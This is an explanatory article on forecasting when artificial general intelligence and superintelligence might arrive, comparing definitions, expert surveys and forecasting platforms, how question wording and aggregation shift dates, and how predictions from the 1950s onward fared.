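# Forecasting when artificial superintelligence will arrive, compared with forecasting artificial general intelligence

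## What do "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean in a forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable people across most cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive fields. Researchers have been guessing when such AI will arrive since the 1950s, and forecasts now also come from surveys, forecasting platforms and mathematical models. Forecasts of ASI are scarcer than forecasts of AGI, and most of them take an existing AGI date and add an estimate of how long it will take to get from AGI to ASI.

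"AGI" and "superintelligence" are too imprecise to forecast a date for, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, and that choice can change the date a lot. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers about two similar-sounding thresholds, one about tasks and the other about occupations. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review of the field for the research organisation RAND, that the median answers were 69 years apart.

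### Thresholds for AGI

AI Impacts uses two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter probabilities and build up a track record, has a question on "weakly general" AI and a harder one on general AI. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* contains the early wording of the "weakly general" question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel, using the institute's own definition. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses two milestones, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe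 both in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

| Threshold | What the AI must do | Human yardstick | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply | Human workers | No named test |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Make every occupation fully automatable | Human workers | No named test |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass four set tests as one system | A typical college-educated person | The tests, or a three-person vote in a dispute |
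| General AI (Metaculus) | Pass a harder set, including robotic assembly of a model car | Varies by test | The tests, a credible claim by the developers, or a vote |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than 5 times the cost of human labour | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | A majority of the panel agrees |
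| SAR (AI Futures Project) | AI research | A team of the best human researchers without AI | A company's hypothetical preference |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | No named test |

The term HLMI has had two meanings. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined it for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, to avoid the associations of "AGI" and "human-level". They defined it as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later conceded that it might have been better to specify "most", and one expert reported being unable to say what a typical human is. AI Impacts kept the name but extended the requirement to every task, so HLMI forecasts from 2013 and 2023 refer to different machines.

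Full automation of labour seems as if it should arrive at about the same time as HLMI in the AI Impacts sense, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay, but the survey's threshold is that every occupation *could* be automated, whether or not anyone has done it. Wording probably explains part of the 69-year gap. The RAND review, drafted mostly by language models under human direction and fact-checking, puts framing effects within a single definition at ten to fifteen years.

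The weak Metaculus question is far more concrete. One system has to:

- pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from person in conversation, at the level of an old chatbot competition's silver prize;
- score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with some common knowledge;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
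- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain its reasoning on, say, an exam problem, which rules out simply combining four specialist programs. These conditions are easy to check, but they fit the ordinary idea of AGI badly. A system could pass all four tests and still be useless in most offices. One that does most office work could also leave the question unresolved, because a developer who trains on the open web can hardly promise that the training data included fewer than ten SAT papers. The general AI question has the same problem with its robotics condition, which excludes a machine that outthinks every scientist but cannot assemble a model car.

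The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is closer to what most people seem to mean by AGI, but nobody could test a system against it, because that would take a trial in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute instead asks when more than half of its panelists will agree that such a system exists, so the panelists are forecasting their own future opinion. The definition compares AI with human performance in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise as workers get better with AI tools. Its cost cap rules out a system that does an accountant's job for ten times an accountant's pay. However, a footnote to the institute's summary words the threshold as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile.

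SAR is narrower than any of these because it covers only AI research. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. It is included because AI research produces better AI. TED-AI is as broad as the institute's AGI but sets a higher standard, using the top expert as its benchmark instead of the 90th-percentile professional.

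Forecasts also often use the terms "transformative AI" and "time horizon". Transformative AI is a less demanding threshold than HLMI in one respect. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that AI could be transformative while complementing people on some tasks, whereas HLMI has to outperform them on all tasks. A time horizon is a measurement rather than a threshold. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, a model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

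### Thresholds for superintelligence

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Müller and Bostrom quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions convey the idea, but neither provides a way to tell whether a particular machine qualifies. For their survey, Müller and Bostrom had to reword the definition as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions.

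Metaculus has tried to be more exact, defining "superintelligent artificial intelligence" as an AI that can perform any task humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. Since nobody can check every task, an AI also counts as superintelligent if it can do any task set for it, or learn to within seven days, given internet access and ordinary computing resources. It may design other systems to do the work, such as a robot footballer or surgeon. The example tasks range from serving food and psychotherapy to Nobel-level science.

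The Metaculus definition covers a very broad range of tasks but does not set a very high bar. An AI that only equals the best human in every field meets it, but falls short of Bostrom's "greatly exceeds". Without the physical tasks, the definition is close to that of TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project treats as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. The project's own definition of ASI specifies how much further an AI must go. At virtually all cognitive tasks, it must be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. Applying this definition requires a scale for measuring those distances, and none exists for most cognitive work, such as running a ministry or judging a legal argument.

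AGI thresholds come with tests more often than ASI thresholds do because there are people who perform at the level an AGI test measures. To test whether a system is "better than the 90th-percentile professional", an examiner could in principle hire such professionals for comparison. A threshold set above the best human has no such comparison group. Chess ratings and checkable proofs get around this problem in their own fields, but a definition that covers virtually all domains includes many where the graders would be less capable than the system they were grading.

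Some forecasters rely instead on people's judgments of whether AGI or superintelligence exists. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included a question on when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Manifold, a prediction-market site, has a market on whether six months or fewer will pass between when its users declare AGI and when they declare superintelligence. The monthly poll used for the AGI date doesn't define the term, and when the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed. Such a market will produce an answer, but it is harder to tell whether that answer reflects what machines can do or how people use the terms.

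### How to read a forecast

A usable forecast spreads probability over many years. Adding up the probabilities from today to a given year gives the cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by then. The median is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the years in which it reaches 25% and 75%. A forecaster with a median of 2050 thinks AGI is as likely to come before 2050 as after, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in that year.

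Many forecasts are also conditional. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median chances are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the condition lowers them to about 20%, 40% and 60%, and moves the year when the chance reaches 50% to the later 2050s. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore makes the panel sound more bullish than it was. The adjusted figures are rough because medians across many people do not multiply exactly.

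Some forecasts also assume certain conditions in the world. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed a long pause, a missed date would be little evidence of whether the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

The forecast date can also depend on which average is used. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could enter any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean much later but had little effect on the median. Both figures exclude respondents who clicked "never".

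### Two ways to put a date on superintelligence

A forecaster can directly estimate when ASI will arrive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did this in September 2024 when he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, but he gave no threshold or probability. Forecasters can use this method more carefully, but they still have to picture a machine nobody has seen and estimate its arrival in a single step.

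The alternative is to forecast AGI first and then the interval between AGI and ASI. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate how likely superintelligence was within two years and within thirty years. casens (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters a similar question in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. People who expect a short interval usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI is improving AI.

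Combining the two steps takes more than adding one number to another. The chance of ASI by year *t* sums over every year *s* in which AGI might arrive:

$$P(\text{ASI by } t)=\sum_{s\le t}P(\text{AGI in } s)\times P(\text{interval}\le t-s\mid \text{AGI in } s)$$

For example, suppose AGI is equally likely to come in 2030, 2032 or 2045, and the interval is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 20 years whichever of those it is. The medians are 2032 and 3 years, which add up to 2035, but the median across the nine equally likely combinations is 2046. The difference comes from the long tails, which real answers also have. In November 2024, the forecasters on the question from casens had a median interval of 42 months, an upper quartile of almost 12 years, and about a tenth of their probability beyond 50 years.

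The interval also depends on which definition of AGI it starts from. The Metaculus interval starts at *weak* AGI, the definition that includes the Atari game. Adding it to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 would be a mistake, because an AI that already beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job is much of the way from weak AGI to superintelligence.

### "Superintelligence" in the news

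"Superintelligence" now also appears in the names of organizations. In 2025 Meta gathered its AI teams under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs, which refers to the lab's goal rather than to anything it had built.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His stated reason, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, was that "the word super is the best word of all". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites and reports, but for now the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that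 people set, which would seem to include spam filters.

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord covers frontier models that companies are already training and deploying. It sets out voluntary controls and audits for them but no capability threshold. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", which only Congress could enact.

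The usage may spread to companies. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge. A headline about "super intelligence" from this period may therefore concern a chatbot, a procurement form or an audit committee rather than AGI or ASI as a forecaster would define them.

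## What dates do surveys and forecasting platforms give?

In forecasts collected since late 2024, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving ranges from 2031 to 2050, or as late as 2098 if AGI is defined as machines being able to do every job. The forecasts used different definitions of AGI and came from very different groups of people. Few respondents gave a date for superintelligence, because few were asked for one.

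### Dates for AGI

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares the first three rounds. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. In 2023 they also gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. That round had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,714 answered the HLMI question.

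AI Impacts collected a fourth set of answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, gives the new HLMI date as 2042. The date moved 19 years earlier in eight years, with 13 of those 19 years coming between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for full automation of labour first moved later, from 2136 to 2164, then earlier, to 2116 and, in the latest round, 2098.

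Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate in 2023. They asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, or about 2042. The direct questions in the same survey gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The projection assumes a constant rate of progress, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

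Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 respondents in 2012–13, and the median estimates gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. For the 90% date, 28 respondents chose "never". The 2040 date is almost the same as the latest AI Impacts date, but this is mostly a coincidence, since Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only has to do most jobs as well as a typical person.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave median dates for AGI of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. These dates are no earlier than the one AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI, even with that condition and a more recent survey. The institute's AGI is also an easier target than HLMI, with no physical work and a looser limit on cost. The reason is presumably who sits on the panel and how the institute asked the question.

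Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, but don't say which of its two AGI questions they mean. They also cite a median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety attending that year's Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 2033.

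The most recent numbers come from a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech, a Romanian technology site, reports the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that such a system already exists, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 19.4% expected one in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds thought that AGI already exists or will arrive by 2031.

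However, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since both views had majority support, at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have held both, and they may expect the breakthrough soon. With a sample this small, chance could shift most of these percentages by eight to ten points in either direction.

### What respondents think about superintelligence

Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median chance of 10% that superintelligence would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 75% that it would arrive within thirty years.

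AI Impacts asks almost the same thing, except that the machines have to be "vastly better than humans at all professions". *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 282 answers, with median probabilities of 10% within two years after HLMI and 60% within thirty. The medians were the same in 2022, and were 10% and 50% in 2016. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but their estimates of how quickly superintelligence would follow hardly changed.

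AI Impacts has the lower thirty-year figure, which is a little surprising because its HLMI already beats people at every task and so starts closer to superintelligence. Its target is also higher, though (all professions instead of most). The difference more likely comes from who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012–13. Of their 170 respondents, 72 came from conferences on AGI, and the median in that group was 90% within thirty years. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, the median was 50% within thirty years and 5% within two.

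Another problem with AI Impacts' wording is that "vastly better" can mean "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A system no more capable than a good accountant would therefore count as vastly better at accountancy if it cost almost nothing to run. Some respondents could have given a high probability while thinking superintelligence in Bostrom's sense was unlikely.

AI Impacts asked another 299 people about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in a version where AI systems do nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. The researchers said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

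- 9% chose "quite likely" (81–100%);
- 20% chose "likely" (61–80%);
- 24% chose "about even chance" (41–60%);
- 24% chose "unlikely" (21–40%);
- 23% chose "quite unlikely" (0–20%).

The median falls in the "about even" band, but the doubters outnumbered the believers by 47% to 29%.

Another 298 people estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up global technological progress, for example tenfold. Their median estimates were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. The thirty-year median is 20 percentage points higher than the one for vastly better machines. Perhaps researchers think that large numbers of HLMI systems would transform technology without becoming much more intelligent. But each person answered only one of the three questions, so there is no way to check whether individuals' views were consistent.

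Cybernews asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive, defining ASI as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. According to Playtech, 5.9% said that ASI already exists, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years. These shares add up to only 39%, so they don't give a median. The 5.9% figure suggests that most of the researchers who think AGI already exists don't think ASI does.

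| Source and date of answers | Respondents | Date for AGI or similar | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 50% by 2040 (HLMI, their version) | 10% within 2 years of HLMI, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Published AI researchers | 50% by 2061 (HLMI), 2136 (full automation) | 10% within 2 years of HLMI, 50% within 30 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 published AI researchers | 50% by 2060 (HLMI), 2164 (full automation) | 10% within 2 years of HLMI, 60% within 30 |
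| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | 50% by 2047 (HLMI), 2116 (full automation) | 10% within 2 years of HLMI, 60% within 30 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | 50% by 2042 (HLMI), 2098 (full automation) | No figure in Portfolio's account |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Anyone who signs up | 50% by 2031 | A separate question on the interval after weak AGI |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety | 50% by 2033 | No date |
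| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | 50% by 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | No date |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | 66% say it exists or will within 5 years | 5.9% say it exists, 20.6% say 6–10 years |

Cybernews is the only pollster in the table that asked when superintelligence would arrive, and its sample is one of the smallest. The other figures on superintelligence count from the arrival of AGI.

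### How the wording changes the date

The forecast gap between HLMI and full automation of labour was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains it, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before people gave a date for full automation, they had to give dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for full automation.

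A subtler change in wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents probabilities and asked for the matching years, and gave the other half years and asked for the matching probabilities. The two questions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the answers to the first implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the answers to the second implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

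The raw answers show the same effect. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that people asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. People asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. AI Impacts combines both groups' answers in its headline result, so its date of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

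Commentators can confuse the definitions when they report the results. Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" definition of HLMI to the AI Impacts findings. Their readers could conclude that researchers expected a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical human in 2047, when the 2047 estimate was for one that outperforms people at every task.

### Who answers

For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses, all of whom had published at six leading venues the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The 2023 survey offered $50 for taking part and had a 15% response rate.

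A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues looked for such bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, although AI Impacts reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. These checks only cover traits that an organiser can look up, so they can't show whether people who expect AGI soon are more likely to respond.

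The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, as Portfolio notes, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Including more of them might well have produced an earlier date. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with American adults. By 2030, 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, against 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

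Some of that last difference must come from the jobs themselves, since current AI is much better at writing code than at stacking shelves. It's also hard to know how much weight to give the staff's answers. The staff work closely with advanced models, but they have also chosen careers in AI and have a financial stake in its success.

The 59 safety leaders are an even more select group. Their median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave a median of 10% to a similar question about AI that set no end date. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on its dangers, so that expectation may be part of why these people were at the summit.

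Müller and Bostrom's groups differed in the same way. The response rate was 65% among people from the AGI conferences, which the two had hosted or organised, and 10% among members of the Greek AI association. The AGI group's median for HLMI was 2040, while the other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. The headline figure of 2040 therefore depends heavily on the group with the highest response rate. In AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

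AI Impacts also surveys a new set of people each time, so a change in its date could mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers replied. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people again, so a change in their average answer means that some of them changed their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small for nine months of rapid progress.

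### How analysts combine the answers

Each AI Impacts respondent supplies only three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points, which gives that person's probability $F_i(t)$ that the milestone has arrived by year $t$. It then takes the mean across all $n$ respondents:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%.

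Taking the median in each year instead can give quite a different result. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by some year at 2%, 5%, 10%, 70% and 95%. The mean is 36% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski found that the real answers for 2040 and 2060 are lopsided in this way, with most people near zero and a minority much higher. The answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clumps, one near zero and the other near certainty, so almost nobody gave an answer close to the average of around 50%.

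The choice of curve matters less. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, which has two parameters and so can match only two of a person's three points exactly. In one poor fit, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Errors like this make little difference to the combined result.

Adamczewski prefers to pool the 2023 survey's answers on HLMI and full automation and take medians, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Using the mean instead, he gets a 50% chance by 2047 for HLMI alone and by 2110 for full automation alone, slightly earlier than the published 2116. He says he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. His case for pooling is stronger, because the two questions describe nearly the same event. He also found that people quote the HLMI date far more often, so when the answers are kept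 separate, people often miss the later date.

He also recommends showing how much the experts disagree, which a single median year doesn't do. He found that the middle half of their estimates for the chance of automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panelists to predict what the panel will later conclude, and the answers are easy to misread. In one case, it asked what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

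Critics, including a writer who goes by titotal, pointed out the error. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (LEAP is the panel's name), the institute then corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The two statements can differ widely. A forecaster who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and that otherwise nobody will. Another might be sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will misjudge it. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance from zero to just under 46% that a majority chooses "rapid". The chance is highest if the forecaster thinks that either just over half of the panel will choose it or nobody will.

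The institute's AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the chance of a majority instead of an expected share. But the date still depends on when people agree, as well as on what machines can do. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers thought AGI was already here, under an easier definition, and 3.9% thought it was impossible. If the panel is as divided when a system first meets the institute's definition, a majority might not recognise it for years. An impressive product could also persuade most panelists before anyone has tried it in every desk job.

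## How did predictions from the 1950s to the early 2010s turn out?

Every prediction that human-level AI would arrive before 2016 was wrong. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, made the best-known ones in the 1950s and 1960s. Forecasts of superhuman machines go back almost as far, and the earliest of them have also failed. Several later ones extend to 2030 or beyond.

### Predictions of human-level AI

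Muehlhauser (2016), working for the Open Philanthropy Project, went back to the original texts of many early predictions. The grant-maker wanted to know how far to discount AI forecasts because of past over-optimism. The Simon and Minsky quotations below come from his review.

| Predictor and year | Prediction | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Machines will handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" | "A visible future" | Too vague to settle, but not within a few decades |
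| Simon, 1957 | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Failed (a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997) |
| Simon, 1960 | In twenty years, machines will have the technical ability to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Failed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | The 1990s | Failed |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | "A machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1973–78 | Failed, but Minsky denied saying it |
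| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Robots as intelligent as people will be common within fifty years | 2038 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, from 1999 | "A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | 2029 | Open |

Writers often date Simon's "any work" line to 1965, but that is when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. That passage doesn't make Simon's technical claim less bold. Even if machines could do every job, people could keep some that machines would do better, as long as the machines were worth more in other jobs.

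The *Life* remark is disputed. It comes from an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. In Darrach's version, Minsky added that the machine would reach genius level within a few months, and that a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". That would be one of the shortest AGI-to-ASI intervals anyone has proposed. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser couldn't find the rebuttal, so what Minsky believed in 1970 remains uncertain. But Minsky published the 1967 prediction under his own name, so critics of early AI can cite that instead.

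The roboticist Moravec estimated how many operations per second would match a human brain, then projected when computers would reach that speed. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both did so early, but neither had human-level intelligence. His forecast had also assumed that suitable software would appear soon after the hardware.

### Predictions of superhuman machines

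| Predictor and year | Prediction | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 | Failed, though he said only "may" |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, causing "an explosive development in science" | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | End of the twentieth century | Failed |
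| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take 10 years | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Failed on the ordinary reading |
| Nick Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century | About 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A "Singularity", with machine intelligence far beyond that of all humans | 2045 | Open |

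Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. By 1970 his estimate was 1994 for an ultraintelligent machine. His central date had moved 15 years later in 11 years, although part of the change may be because the second target was harder. In 1962 he also estimated that the project would cost about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

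Only the 1965 version includes anything like a probability, since Good called the outcome more probable than not. A forecaster who says that may expect to be wrong almost half the time, so the 1965 miss is mild evidence against Good's judgment. The 1962 and 1970 misses are harder to excuse because those versions gave no such probability.

The prediction by Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, is harder to prove wrong. He wrote that we would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, which could be true even if nobody had built it yet. A determined defender could argue that the chips of 2023 were enough. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 hasn't arrived.

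Kurzweil's two dates put the Singularity 16 years after a machine can pass for human in conversation. But he uses "Singularity" to mean a transformation of human life that includes people merging with their machines, so ASI could exist well before anyone agreed that the Singularity had happened.

### How the funding cycles worked

Funding for AI has risen and collapsed more than once, and researchers call the collapses "AI winters". The cycle usually starts when researchers get a program working on a small problem, and they or the press promise a much larger result. Governments or companies invest, then withdraw after the program fails on realistic problems and a deadline passes.

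The publicity for the perceptron, an early neural network built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, is the standard example of a promise. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Funding for the approach then fell to almost nothing, according to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, so the funders who gave up on the approach also forecast poorly.

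Machine translation also fell short of predictions. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, found that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". The government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government, which used his report to justify ending support at all but two universities.

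Missed milestones were only one cause. Funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also fell around this time, and a new law, the Mansfield Amendment, had required the agency to fund research tied to military missions. Historians disagree about whether there was a general winter. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the decade from about 1975 a boom.

The boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the research funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. The industry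 grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

The market had begun to weaken even before that peak. Companies found expert systems expensive to maintain and unreliable on cases that the rules didn't cover. Demand for Lisp machines, costly computers designed for AI programs, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had come to match their performance. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in the early 1990s, having built parallel computers but not the reasoning machines it had originally planned.

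Senior researchers had expected this. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott and others warned that expectations were too high. Minsky himself told *Fortune* that year that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques on cheaper computers.

The AI winters are better evidence about selling AI products than about predicting when AGI will arrive. Muehlhauser thinks that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs, and a search for published dates for human-level AI supports him. It found only three between 1971 and 1992, two from Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. ALPAC was also judging a narrow application, translation software. The winters do show that heavy investment is poor evidence that a milestone is near, since investors were still spending heavily when the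 expert-systems market began to decline.

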